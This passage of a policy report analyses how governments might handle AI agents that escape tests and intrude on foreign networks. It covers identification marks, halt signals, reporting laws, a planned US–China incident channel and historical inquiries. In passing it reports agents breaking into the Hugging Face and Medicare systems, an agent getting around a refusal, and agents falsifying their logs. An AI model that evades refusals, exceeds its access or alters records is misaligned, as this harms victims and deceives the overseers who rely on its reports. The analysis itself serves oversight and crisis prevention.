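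| what harm it could do? | Sometimes, if its weapons are visible | Partly, from the access it has gained |
| how it is marked? | Yes | Yes, if it carries a mark |
| whether a person is directing it? | No | No |
| which state or company is using it? | Not reliably | Not reliably |
| how it will react to an attack? | No | No |

The two columns match in the bottom three rows, so drones already have some of the problems people associate with software. Several countries may buy the same model of drone, and a private contractor may operate it for a navy. An agent is harder to deal with mainly because its victim may not notice it, as happened with Australia's Medicare portal.

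Paint, a light or a radio beacon can be enough to mark a drone. An AI agent could carry a phone number for the developer's staff and a digital signature, a code that only the developer can produce but anyone can check. If the signature were valid for only one connection, a thief could not reuse a copy elsewhere. Investigators could also use this kind of identifier as evidence.

Marking would suit security tests and commercial agents, whose owners have little reason to hide. Intelligence agencies would refuse to mark their agents because doing so would expose them. An escaped agent might also lose its mark by leaving through a route its developer had not foreseen. The agents that broke into Hugging Face used other people's accounts and servers, so a mark attached to OpenAI's own traffic might never have reached the victim. A valid signature would therefore help C find the right company quickly,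 but C could conclude very little from a missing one.

Two ships can agree on a signal, such as a flag that means "I am turning to port". The equivalent for agents might be a standard message telling them that they have entered a closed system and must stop. But developers try to train agents to ignore instructions from strangers, because attackers hide commands in web pages and files to take agents over. An agent could safely make an exception for a message that can only halt it. Criminals would then use the message to protect their own servers from security researchers' agents, though that seems tolerable. The message would not help with an agent that ignores it, and the Medicare agent had already treated a refusal as an obstacle to get around.

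Exclusion zones for drones are difficult to agree on because the most dangerous places are usually disputed, and a government that keeps its drones out may seem to be giving up its claim. A list of forbidden targets for software need not reopen a territorial dispute, because no country claims a right to run another's hospitals. But these targets can be hard to recognise because a hospital may rent space in a data centre that also serves shops and law firms, and an agent could enter the hospital's server before identifying what it was for. A public list of protected addresses would help careful developers, but it would also show attackers where important systems are.

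The ban on mock attacks is harder to adapt. Aiming a gun at a ship is threatening even if nobody fires, and the nearest equivalent is an agent gaining control of a power station's switches without using them. States could agree not to do that while continuing to spy, much as the 1972 agreement lets surveillance ships watch from a safe distance. But an agent that copies a power company's files may need the same access as one preparing to shut the station down, so a victim that discovered the access would have to guess its purpose.

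A regular review of cases looks like the easiest part to copy, because it does not require anyone to identify an agent during an attack. American and Chinese specialists could meet to review a few incidents that are no longer very sensitive. The Hugging Face case would be a good start, since both companies involved have published so much about it. The specialists could compare how long each developer took to recognise its own agents, and learn what an accidental intrusion looks like. Because the systems change every few months, quarterly meetings would make more sense than yearly ones. Staff from the developers would have to attend, because the governments would need them to explain the logs.

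### Can rules work without identity or control?

One view is that naval rules are a poor model for AI incidents because they assume that each side can identify the other and control its own forces. A Soviet captain sailed under a flag, could see the American ship in front of him and obeyed orders from Moscow. On this view, AI incidents are dangerous because an agent may show no sign of who sent it and may have stopped following its owner's instructions.

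Ships can also be hard to identify, as the attack on the USS *Liberty* showed. In 2009 the *Impeccable*'s crew could see the cargo ships, but someone still had to work out whether they were acting for the Chinese government. But a navy at sea usually has few suspects, while a hospital that finds an agent in its network could suspect several governments, many criminals and every large AI developer.

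The objection about control is more serious. Navies could enforce the 1972 agreement through ordinary discipline, because a captain who ignored it risked his career. An agent has no career to lose, and in the 2026 break-ins the agents did things their developer had not intended. A rule that depends on the agent's restraint during an encounter may therefore fail when a country needs it.

Ships that cannot manoeuvre have long shown two red lights, one above the other, so that others know to keep away. Shugart recommends a similar signal for uncrewed systems. A drone could carry a simple circuit that switches on a light or beacon when it loses contact with its operator. Such a signal is harder to arrange for an escaped agent, because the developer may not know it has escaped, as in both 2026 break-ins. Developers could give agents access keys that expire every hour unless a person renews them,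 but that would not stop an agent using stolen keys.

For software, the useful rules would mostly apply to owners before and after an encounter, rather than to agents during it. A state could require developers to contain risky tests, keep records that agents cannot alter, and staff a phone line for foreign victims. Its own armed forces would have to follow the same rules. Other countries could check some of this by calling the line or asking for records at the next review.

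Such rules also change what a victim should conclude from the incidents that still happen. Suppose, using invented numbers, that without the rules C would find 100 unexplained agents in its networks over several years, 50 sent by states and 50 escaped from tests. If better containment cuts the escapes to 10 and states carry on as before, states will have sent 50 of the remaining 60, so C should be 83% sure that the next one is deliberate, up from 50%. There would be fewer accidents to misattribute, but an innocent government would find it harder to convince C that one had happened. Naval rules have the same effect, because a captain who sees guns aimed at his ship has more reason to be afraid once mock attacks are rare.

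If states sent only 10 agents while accidents stayed at 50, C's estimate would fall to 17%, and C might begin to excuse real attacks. If both fell to 10, the estimate would still be 50%, but C would have 20 incidents to investigate instead of 100.

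## The US–China AI incident channel

In late September 2026 the American and Chinese governments each announced that they would set up a channel for AI incidents. They already had lines for other emergencies, but in several past crises American officials called Beijing and could not find anyone willing to talk.

### Calls that went unanswered

The American and Chinese presidents have had a direct telephone link since 1998. After American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, President Jiang Zemin did not speak to President Clinton for almost a week. The defence ministries agreed to set up their own line in 2008.

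On 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter and an American EP-3 surveillance plane collided near Hainan. American diplomats and attachés in Beijing called their usual contacts for hours but reached no one who would discuss it. That evening, about twelve hours after the collision, a Chinese assistant foreign minister met the US ambassador, Joseph Prueher, and told him that the American plane had caused it. Washington still did not know the condition of the plane's crew.

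China deliberately cut contact in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan early that month. Within days of the visit, Beijing cancelled talks between senior commanders and suspended the maritime safety meetings held under the 1998 agreement. Those meetings resumed only in April 2024, about 20 months later, according to UA.News' *США и Китай согласовали повестку морских групп на 2027 год*.

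On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. The Pentagon immediately requested a secure call between Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin and his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, but China refused. China had already said publicly that the balloon was a civilian weather craft that had strayed off course. American officials insisted that it was built for spying, but in June President Biden said the wind had blown it off course and suggested that Xi Jinping had not known where it was. This is probably the closest parallel to a runaway AI agent, because one country's machine entered another, perhaps without orders, and its owner's explanation did little to ease tensions.

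American officials often attribute China's silence to its political system. Officers and diplomats cannot discuss a crisis with foreigners until the top leadership has agreed on a position, which takes time. Kurt Campbell, then Biden's chief adviser on Asia, said in 2021 that a hotline to Beijing had rung for hours in an empty room. Other Americans think Beijing withholds contact to punish Washington or to keep American crews near the Chinese coast worried about what would follow an accident.

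Chinese officials give political reasons. In 2022 they said Pelosi's visit had caused the break. In 2023 the defence ministry said the United States had failed to create the right atmosphere for a call when it shot down the balloon. Some Chinese officials and scholars also object to crisis lines in principle, comparing them to a seat belt that encourages a driver to speed. They argue that if American planes stayed away from the Chinese coast, there would be no collisions that required a call.

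These explanations suggest different remedies. If officials are waiting for permission, the two governments can agree in advance what a message should look like and who may answer it, as Washington and Moscow did for their risk reduction centres. That might have helped in 2001, but not in 2022 or 2023, when Beijing had decided not to talk. The seat-belt objection is weaker for AI, because a warning about an escaped agent does not make surveillance flights safer. Beijing also answers when it wants to hear the message. In October 2020, American intelligence suggested that China feared an attack. General Mark Milley, the most senior US officer, phoned his Chinese counterpart, who took the call, and told him that none was coming.

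### From unofficial talks to New York

Researchers from the two countries discussed AI emergencies well before their governments did. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing began a series of meetings on AI and security in 2019. In Venice in September 2024, Chinese and Western scientists signed a statement urging governments to prepare together for AI emergencies, including by reporting incidents. Participants in such meetings cannot commit their governments, but they can try out ideas that officials are not yet free to discuss.

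The US and Chinese governments held their first talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Biden and Xi had agreed to them. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. The two sides issued no joint statement and did not meet again on the subject before Biden left office. But in November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons (Centrum.cz, *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*).

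AI returned to the agenda after the break-ins of 2026. On 20 September, days before Xi's visit to Washington, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng discussed it during trade talks at JPMorgan Chase's New York headquarters. Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a mechanism for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, according to LB.ua's *США запропонували Китаю запровадити механізм сповіщення про інциденти зі ШІ* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the discussion the first AI dialogue under the trade consultations.

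Using the trade talks was convenient because the two teams already met regularly. But neither Bessent's department nor He's negotiators command military forces or run the agencies that watch for intrusions. A few days earlier, at a security forum in Beijing, a researcher from CNA, an American naval research centre, had argued that the two militaries should also discuss AI, especially its use in nuclear command (UDN's *陸學者：美欲AI對話 拖延中國發展*).

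### One agreement, two announcements

The White House published a fact sheet late on 25 September, after Xi's visit had ended, and China published its own text the next day. The passages on AI in both texts are short, and ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes them.

| | White House, 25 September | Chinese government, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Talks | The two countries "established" the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | The two sides agreed on "the establishment of the China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
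| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | The same, with "AI" for "SI" |
| Next meeting | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | They agreed to establish "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | The same, with "AI" for "SI" |

The two governments' statements are worded so similarly that officials almost certainly worked from a common draft. The American version would have allowed a meeting in October, while the Chinese version specified the month. The White House also described the dialogue as already established, but both governments announced only an agreement to set up the channel.

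The most visible difference is the name. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, both sides agreed to call AI "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term. China's foreign ministry replied that it "respects the US side's wording" but continued to write "artificial intelligence", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. Because "super intelligence" usually means a system far more capable than people, a government looking for an excuse could claim that the term did not cover an ordinary commercial agent in a hospital network. The White House clearly means AI in general, so the risk is small, but a shared definition would remove it.

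The more important change is that the two governments announced a channel for communication, which either could leave unused. Five days earlier, Bessent had described a mechanism for mutual notification.

Neither announcement defines an incident, names the staff at either end, sets a response time or requires anyone to answer. Berkowitz noted at the time that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would tell the other. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, asked whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash would count as an incident.

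The memorandum that created the 1963 hotline did not list triggers either, but it specified the cable routes, machines and encryption. A closer precedent is the understanding on cyber crime that Obama and Xi reached in September 2015. It called for timely responses when either country asked for information or help concerning malicious cyber activity, and it provided for a hotline to resolve problems with those requests. The 2026 announcements therefore include a weaker duty to answer than the 2015 understanding did.

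### What happened in November

Bessent described the channel more fully in a speech in New York on 10 November. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports him saying either side would be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents. He also expected the two governments to compare how they test advanced models before release. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he warned his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries.

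The words "promptly" and "serious" were new, and so far only the American side seems to have used them in public. The threshold had changed twice. On 20 September Bessent spoke of threats to national security, the announcements a few days later covered "incidents" of any kind, and by November the incidents had to be serious. The Medicare break-in would meet the wording of the announcements, but it was hardly a threat to national security, and people could disagree about whether it was serious.

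On 16 November the US Commerce Department issued rules to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced Nvidia chips outside the United States. China threatened countermeasures the next day, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Global Times (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control. Its account does not mention the incident channel. The next day, Bessent said on CNBC that the presidents had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this, and China's published account did not mention limits on military systems.

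The two governments had planned to hold the next AI dialogue on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan. No public report that the meeting took place seems to have appeared by early December, and neither government has published any result. By comparison, American and Chinese officials held farm talks in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, and China's commerce ministry announced them the following day, according to Anews' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026). The lack of a similar announcement about the AI talks is mild evidence that the two sides postponed them or had little to announce, though both may have chosen to keep them quiet. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

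### What developers must tell their own governments

Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told the US government broadcaster Voice of America that both countries would need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents before the two governments could agree on a threshold for notifying each other.

Several laws already set deadlines. The last column below applies each deadline to the Medicare break-in, which OpenAI discovered on 11 August, assuming the law covered it.

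| Rules | Deadline after discovery | Latest date for a report on the Medicare break-in |
|---|---|---|
| California, Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 26 August |
| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours | 14 August |
| European Union, code of practice under the AI Act | 2 days if critical infrastructure is badly disrupted, 5 days for a serious cyber breach | 16 August |
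| China, network incident rules, in force since November 2025 | 1 hour for operators of critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most others | 11 August |

OpenAI wrote to Services Australia on 10 September, two weeks after a report would have been due under even the longest of these deadlines. But that report would have gone to a regulator, which would still have had to tell Australia.

None of the four sets of rules clearly covers a case like this. California's law applies to developers of the largest models and is mainly about deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks. It covers a loss of control over a model only if someone is hurt or killed, and a model that deceives its own developer only if this markedly raises the risk of a catastrophe. An agent's attack on a hospital would qualify if it killed patients, but copying statistics from a government server probably would not. New York amended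 its law to follow California's closely. In Europe, the AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general models to report serious incidents without undue delay, but the precise deadlines come from a voluntary code, and it is uncertain how far they apply to harm outside Europe.

China's rules have the shortest reporting deadlines, but they apply mainly to the victims of an incident. A Chinese hospital whose network goes down must report a sufficiently serious incident within hours, while a Chinese developer whose agent has broken into an American hospital may not have to report anything, because the developer's own network is working normally.

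If an American AI agent attacked a Chinese hospital, Beijing could hear about it from the hospital the same afternoon, while the American developer might have up to 15 days to tell California's Office of Emergency Services. That office may pass reports to the federal government, but the law does not require it to. Beijing could therefore ask Washington about an attack that no American official had heard of. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, although Congress had not created a federal reporting requirement to replace theirs.

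A short rule could fill this gap by requiring a developer to tell its national government within hours if it has reason to think that one of its agents has entered someone else's network without permission, at home or abroad. The developer should not wait to confirm the harm, because the victim is better placed to do that. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri proposes that the two governments discuss a related subject, what developers must do before they release a system.

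### Which incidents, and who answers

Specialists disagree about how serious an incident should be before one government tells the other. Triolo expects reportable incidents to include any in which an autonomous agent gets into websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the two sides would probably focus on incidents that gravely harm people or the economy, such as an AI system accidentally attacking a hospital and forcing it to close.

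If the victims of the 2026 break-ins had been Chinese, Triolo's trigger would have covered both attacks, while Chan's would probably have covered neither. Triolo's lower threshold seems better for a new channel, because a government often cannot tell on the first day how much harm an intrusion will do. Chan's would be easier to accept politically, but the first message between officials who had never dealt with each other might then be about dead patients.

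Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, separates accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. This distinction is useful for reviewing an incident afterwards but difficult to use as a trigger for the channel, because the cause may be unknown on the first day. A government would not report an attack it had ordered, but it might report criminals on its own territory, so the channel should not exclude deliberate attacks. Sisson adds that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure should quickly reach both leaders.

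Triolo thinks each side would need dedicated technical staff, who could work in existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies. The obvious American candidate is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office that tests models with their developers. China has an AI safety association that links several research institutes. Both would have people able to read an agent's logs, but neither was set up to handle crises or speak for its government.

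The State Department's Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, by contrast, has officers on duty day and night who know how to send a notice in an agreed format, but they are not AI specialists. The center could run the American end of the channel, with the Commerce Department's technicians on call. China would need a similar arrangement, and its duty officers would need advance permission to acknowledge messages and answer simple technical questions. Otherwise, calls on the new line may go unanswered, as they have on the old ones.

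### A model first message

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent, and at 14:00 on a Monday, Beijing time, the agent gets into the network of a hospital group in Nanjing. Its patient records become unavailable, and surgeons postpone operations. The company notices at 04:00 on Tuesday that its agent has been connecting to machines in China. It stops the test and by 06:00 has told the American government. Washington should send its first message by 08:00, two hours later, even though it knows very little. The message could read:

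> Notice 1, Tuesday, 08:00 Beijing time. An AI agent that a private American company was testing entered a computer network in Nanjing at about 14:00 on Monday. We believe the network belongs to a hospital group. The US government did not order this. The company tells us it did not intend it, but we have not yet checked that. The company stopped the test at 04:10 and cancelled the agent's accounts, but other copies may still be running. We attach the network addresses, account names and file names that the agent used, so that your technicians can find and block it. We do not know whether the agent copied or changed patient records, or whether it entered other networks. The company has preserved its logs, and the code below is a digital fingerprint of them taken at 07:30. Please preserve the hospital's records and name a technician whom ours can call. Our duty officer is available at all hours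 on the number below. We will write again by 14:00 today, even if we have learned nothing new. We are sorry for the harm to patients.

The message leaves out the company's name and the weakness the agent used to get in. Washington should supply the name soon, though it may need a few hours to confirm it has the right company. Disclosing the weakness is a harder choice, because the hospital needs to fix it but American hospitals may have the same one. The apology expresses regret without accepting legal responsibility, so government lawyers might approve it.

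Chinese officials could check some of the message very quickly.

| Claim | What China could check | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| The agent used these addresses, accounts and files | Compare them with the hospital's own records | Within hours |
| The test has stopped | See whether the agent's traffic ends, though a dormant copy could escape notice | Within hours, but incompletely |
| Another message will come by 14:00 | Wait for it | The same day |
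| Nobody has changed the logs since 07:30 | Recalculate the fingerprint | Once Washington hands over the logs |
| The company did not intend the attack | Read the agent's instructions and question the staff | Weeks later, if the company and Washington agree |
| The US government did not order it | No direct check | Perhaps never |

A digital fingerprint is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single character produces a different code, so China could later confirm that nobody had edited the logs after 07:30. The fingerprint would not reveal what the logs contain, so Washington could send it before deciding whether to share the logs. But it cannot show that the logs were accurate at 07:30. Someone might have edited them earlier, or the agent might have falsified them, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

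The technical list should do more than the denial to persuade Chinese officials. If American spies had launched the attack, an accurate list would expose servers and accounts they might want to use again. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an innocent American government would send a list that checks out 60% of the time, and a guilty one would do so 15% of the time. If the list checks out, Chinese officials who put the chance of American guilt at 50% would lower it to 20%. Those who started at 90% would still be at about 69%, which is one reason to send the message before they have spent a day blaming Washington.

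If Beijing asks first, the Americans can send a short holding reply with a time for the next message. They should not deny American involvement until their developers have answered.

American officials would doubt the same message more if a Chinese company's agent had hit an American hospital. Chinese law requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work, so they would give little weight to a description of the company as "private". Chinese officials could make a similar complaint about American AI companies with military contracts. In both cases, records from the victim's network would be more persuasive than any description of the company.

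### Doubts in both capitals

Many American doubts about the channel stem from the record of unanswered calls. China refused to discuss a balloon, and it might also refuse to discuss an AI agent. Supporters of the channel can reply that practical talks between the two militaries have recently held up better. According to UA.News, American and Chinese officers met in Shanghai to discuss safety at sea in the same week as the Shenzhen summit, only days after the new chip rules. They also agreed on a schedule of working meetings for 2027. But China previously suspended these talks for 20 months over Taiwan. The AI channel may well survive disputes about trade and chips but close in a crisis over Taiwan, when a misread intrusion would be most dangerous.

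Some Chinese experts suspect Washington's motives. In September Wu Xinbo, who heads an institute of international studies at Fudan University, said the United States might be using the dialogue to delay China's AI development and that China must be very careful. He also thought the two countries should discuss the risks and consider common rules. A channel for warnings would not by itself slow Chinese research, but the United States might use information sent through it against Chinese companies.

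China has some reason to worry that incident notices could lead to sanctions. Bessent leads the AI dialogue for the United States, and his department, the Treasury, also imposes sanctions. On 1 December China's commerce ministry complained that the Treasury had sanctioned Chinese AI start-ups over alleged theft of trade secrets, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’*. A Chinese developer that admitted losing control of an agent would be sending evidence to a government that might punish it. The two countries could promise not to use incident notices as grounds for sanctions, and could move the channel out of the Treasury. Washington would probably refuse to protect a company that lied in its notice or caused the harm deliberately, and an exception for those cases would be reasonable. Triolo thinks the channel's survival in tense periods would depend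 on how well it protects sensitive information.

Others doubt that the two governments will go much further. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship will allow. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails that might make the United States lose its lead. Chan thinks an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely. But an incident channel needs much less agreement than a treaty, since each country could keep developing whatever it liked.

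The argument for setting up a channel despite these doubts is that the two governments would otherwise have to improvise in an emergency. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher who called an AI hotline "a step in the right direction" in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in November, pointed out that neither government has a clear way to assure the other that an agent in its infrastructure was not a deliberate attack. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University would start with a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do at home. The governments could also exchange duty officers' numbers and send a harmless test message every day, without first agreeing on what counts as an incident. The tests would alert Washington before an emergency if Beijing stopped answering.

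## The Dogger Bank inquiry and the MH17 investigations

A government can use a hotline to deny ordering an attack, but someone still has to find out whether the denial is true. Russia was the accused state in two well-known investigations of this kind. In 1904 it helped set up the Dogger Bank inquiry into its own navy and accepted the result. After a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 in 2014, Russia took part in an accident inquiry, but it opposed the criminal investigation and rejected every ruling against it.

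### Ten minutes of gunfire in the North Sea

In October 1904 Russia was losing a war with Japan and sent its Baltic Fleet around the world to join the fighting. Russian agents had warned that Japanese torpedo boats might be waiting in European waters. These boats were small, hard to spot and able to sink a battleship, and the Russian crews were very nervous. *Anglo-Russian Relations and the Dogger Bank Incident 1902-1905* (Smith, 1955) quotes an engineer on board who wrote that half the men slept beside loaded guns and that one ship had reported seeing two balloons.

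On the evening of 21 October a supply ship that had fallen behind with engine trouble fired on a Swedish vessel and radioed that torpedo boats were attacking it. At about 1 a.m. Admiral Zinovy Rozhestvensky's battleships reached the Dogger Bank, a fishing ground off the English coast, where some 30 trawlers from Hull were at work. The fishermen sent up a green rocket, their usual signal for which way to trawl. Lookouts on the flagship then thought they saw an unlit torpedo boat coming towards them, and the admiral gave the order to fire.

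The Russians fired for ten to twelve minutes. They sank one trawler, damaged five, killed two fishermen and wounded six, one of whom died the following May. They also hit their own cruiser *Aurora*. Then they sailed on without helping anyone. Another Russian division had passed the same trawlers earlier that night. Its admiral had turned a searchlight on the nearest boats, seen that they were harmless and moved on.

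### How close Britain and Russia came to war

Lord Lansdowne, the British foreign secretary, demanded that the fleet stop at Vigo in Spain and leave behind the officers responsible. He told the Russian ambassador on 26 October that if it sailed past, "we might find ourselves at war before the week was over". The next day the Admiralty told its commander at Gibraltar that he might have to stop the Russians "by persuasion if possible, but by force if necessary". Persuasion meant surrounding the Russians with six battleships, four armoured cruisers and every available destroyer, so that they could give in without disgrace.

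Lansdowne's warning may have been partly a bargaining move. The order to Gibraltar is better evidence of the danger, because it was not meant for the Russians to read. The public read it only a generation later, when Britain published its diplomatic documents and newspapers ran stories such as *War Was Very Near* (1929), now in the Papers Past archive of the New Zealand press.

France wanted to prevent a war because it was allied with Russia, had settled its colonial disputes with Britain only that April, and might have had to choose between them. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Dogger Bank Case* credits France with suggesting an international inquiry. The origin is less clear from the documents that Smith uses, which show that Lansdowne proposed an inquiry to the Russian ambassador on 27 October and St Petersburg proposed one to London the next day. France may have encouraged both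 governments, and it probably helped that each could claim the idea. According to the Poverty Bay Herald's *North Sea Commission* (1904), two Russian newspapers called the eventual agreement a triumph over British jingoism and praised French influence as a lightning conductor.

This form of inquiry already existed on paper in the Hague Convention of 1899, which let governments set up a joint commission to report on the facts and left them free to decide how to respond. The convention included it because separate Spanish and American boards had reached opposite conclusions about why the American battleship *Maine* exploded in Havana harbour in 1898.

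Britain asked for a commission that would establish the facts and also decide who was responsible and how much blame each person deserved. Russia first tried to delete "responsibility", then objected to "blame" because the French word for it suggested punishment. The dispute caused a new crisis in November, and the Russian ambassador warned his government that Britain would act alone if Russia backed out, according to a report in Papers Past.

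An added phrase settled the matter. The *Declaration Between the United Kingdom and Russia* (UK Treaty Series, 1904), signed on 25 November, required the commission to assess the blame attaching to British and Russian subjects "or to the subjects of other countries". This let Russia say that the inquiry might equally find Japanese sailors guilty, and Britain gave up nothing because it was sure that no Japanese sailors had been present.

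By then the worst danger had passed. Within a week of the shooting, Russia had agreed to an inquiry and to holding the fleet at Vigo. The fleet left on 1 November after putting four officers ashore as witnesses. British warships followed it, and when the Russians stopped, the British formed up for battle. An inquiry that takes months can still help in the first week, because agreeing to hold one gives an angry government a reason to wait. In 1904 Britain also had a fleet in place to make sure Russia kept its word.

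### What the five admirals heard

Britain appointed Sir Lewis Beaumont to the commission and Russia appointed Fyodor Dubasov. France chose Ernest Fournier, who presided, and the United States chose Charles Davis. These four picked the fifth member, Hermann von Spaun of Austria-Hungary. The five decided by majority vote, so neither Britain nor Russia could block a finding alone. To get the finding it wanted, either country had to persuade at least two of the three members from other countries.

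The hearings opened in Paris on 19 January 1905. The Conversation's *Churkin's promise* says that British and Russian representatives questioned each other's witnesses much as lawyers do in a criminal trial. Fishermen from Hull and the Russian officers testified. Papers Past's *The North Sea Commission* reports that Beaumont pressed for public sittings and got reporters admitted while witnesses gave evidence. Russia maintained that torpedo boats had attacked.

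Because it is difficult to prove that a torpedo boat was not there, Britain looked for places one could have come from. It asked governments around the North Sea and the Baltic whether they had helped the Japanese, and all of them said no. The list of evidence kept by Royal Museums Greenwich also includes a note from the Japanese ambassador, instructions to British coastguards, and reports from customs officers about harbours where such boats might have hidden. None of these would settle the matter alone, and Japan would have denied involvement anyway, but together they indicated that a Japanese torpedo boat would have had almost nowhere to refuel.

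Russia controlled some of the most important evidence, and the declaration required each side to help only "to the utmost extent which they may find possible". Rozhestvensky was at sea with his fleet. Russia sent no officer from the *Aurora* and did not produce its log. The British learned of the damage to the ship from an intercepted radio message. The commissioners noted that they lacked important information about why the firing to port had continued.

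### A verdict Russia could accept

The admirals reported in late February, about 18 weeks after the shooting, and stated for each finding whether they were unanimous. The American ambassador in London sent the text to Washington, where the State Department published it (Choate, 1905).

| Question | Finding | Who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Did the trawlers do anything hostile? | No | All five |
| Were there torpedo boats among them or nearby? | No | A majority, with Dubasov against |
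| Was opening fire justified? | No | A majority, with Dubasov against |
| Who was responsible? | Rozhestvensky | A majority |
| Did he try to spare boats he recognised as trawlers? | Yes, he did everything he could | All five |
| Was he right to sail on? | Yes, because he could not be sure the danger was over | All five |
| Should he have told nearby ports that the trawlers needed help? | Yes | A majority |

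The admirals guessed that the first target had been the *Aurora*, which had no light visible from behind. They ended by declaring that their findings did not discredit the "military qualities or the humanity" of Rozhestvensky or his men.

Britain got the findings it cared about: the fishermen were innocent, there had been no torpedo boats and the admiral was responsible. Russia could still describe the shooting as an honourable mistake. Rozhestvensky's first report had accused the trawlers of complicity with the attackers, and Dubasov dropped this accusation when he joined the unanimous finding about them. He kept the claim about unknown vessels, so his government never had to admit that it had been wrong. Publishing his dissent did Britain little harm, because it was clear that he had been outvoted.

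The Spectator (1905) said the admirals had put responsibility where it belonged while giving full weight to the circumstances. A less friendly comment, quoted in the Gisborne Times' *North Sea Commission* (1905), was that the award was "diplomatically designed" to end the matter quietly and that nobody was likely to be punished. Both descriptions seem fair. Lansdowne had originally demanded adequate punishment for anyone found guilty, but he did not get it.

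On 9 March Russia paid £65,000, about $300,000 at the time. The Permanent Court of Arbitration presents this as Russia accepting the decision and paying damages, but Smith notes that Russia had promised to compensate the fishermen whatever the commission found. The payment shows that Russia kept its promise, but is weaker evidence that it agreed with the verdict. The promise was still useful because it let the commissioners decide the facts without also deciding who would pay.

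The commission may not have changed many minds in the British government. King Edward VII, who had at first called the attack "a most dastardly outrage", wrote on 29 October that the admiral had surely taken the trawlers for Japanese torpedo boats. The commission, whose hearings began nearly three months later, reached much the same conclusion. It did clear Japan, and the neutral countries that might have sheltered Japanese boats, of involvement in the supposed torpedo-boat attack, which had not happened. It also gave the British and Russian governments an account of the night that neither had written.

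### Two investigations of one crash

On 17 July 2014 a missile destroyed flight MH17 over the part of eastern Ukraine where Russian-backed separatists were fighting the Ukrainian army. All 298 people on board died, 196 of them Dutch. Four days later Russia voted with the rest of the UN Security Council for Resolution 2166, which called for a full international investigation and for those responsible to be held to account. Ukraine had the right to investigate the crash because it happened on Ukrainian territory, but it handed the accident inquiry to the Dutch Safety Board.

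Air accident inquiries follow the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation. Fowler explains in *Airline Shootdown Incidents* that they look for causes so that airlines and governments can prevent future crashes, and that they do not rule on guilt or liability. Pilots and engineers are more likely to describe their mistakes to someone who is not trying to convict them, and a government risks less by taking part.

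In October 2015 the board concluded that a Buk, a Soviet-designed anti-aircraft missile, had exploded just outside the cockpit. The wreckage and the crew's bodies contained steel fragments shaped like bow ties. Among the weapons in the region, only one type of Buk warhead contained fragments of that shape. The board calculated that the missile had come from an area of about 320 square kilometres, but it did not say who had fired it. It also criticised Ukraine for leaving the airspace open to airliners, a criticism that a body trying to build a case against Russia might have left out.

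Police and prosecutors from the Netherlands, Australia, Belgium, Malaysia and Ukraine formed a separate Joint Investigation Team to look for suspects. By June 2015, according to The Moscow Times (2015), experts had cited intercepted radio traffic, photographs, videos and satellite images as evidence that separatists had fired a Buk brought from Russia. In 2016 the team placed the launch in a field near Pervomaiskyi, in separatist territory, and said the launcher had returned to Russia afterwards. In 2018 it traced the launcher to the Russian army's 53rd Anti-Aircraft Missile Brigade, and the Dutch and Australian governments formally held Russia responsible the next day.

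Keeping the Safety Board's inquiry separate from the criminal investigation led Russia to take part in the former. Russia sent experts to the Safety Board's inquiry but gave the criminal team much less help, as Scoop's *The Problems with an MH17 Tribunal* observed at the time. The separation also gave other countries an account of the cause that did not depend on the prosecution, although Russia disputed the Safety Board's technical findings.

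### The vetoed tribunal and the later rulings

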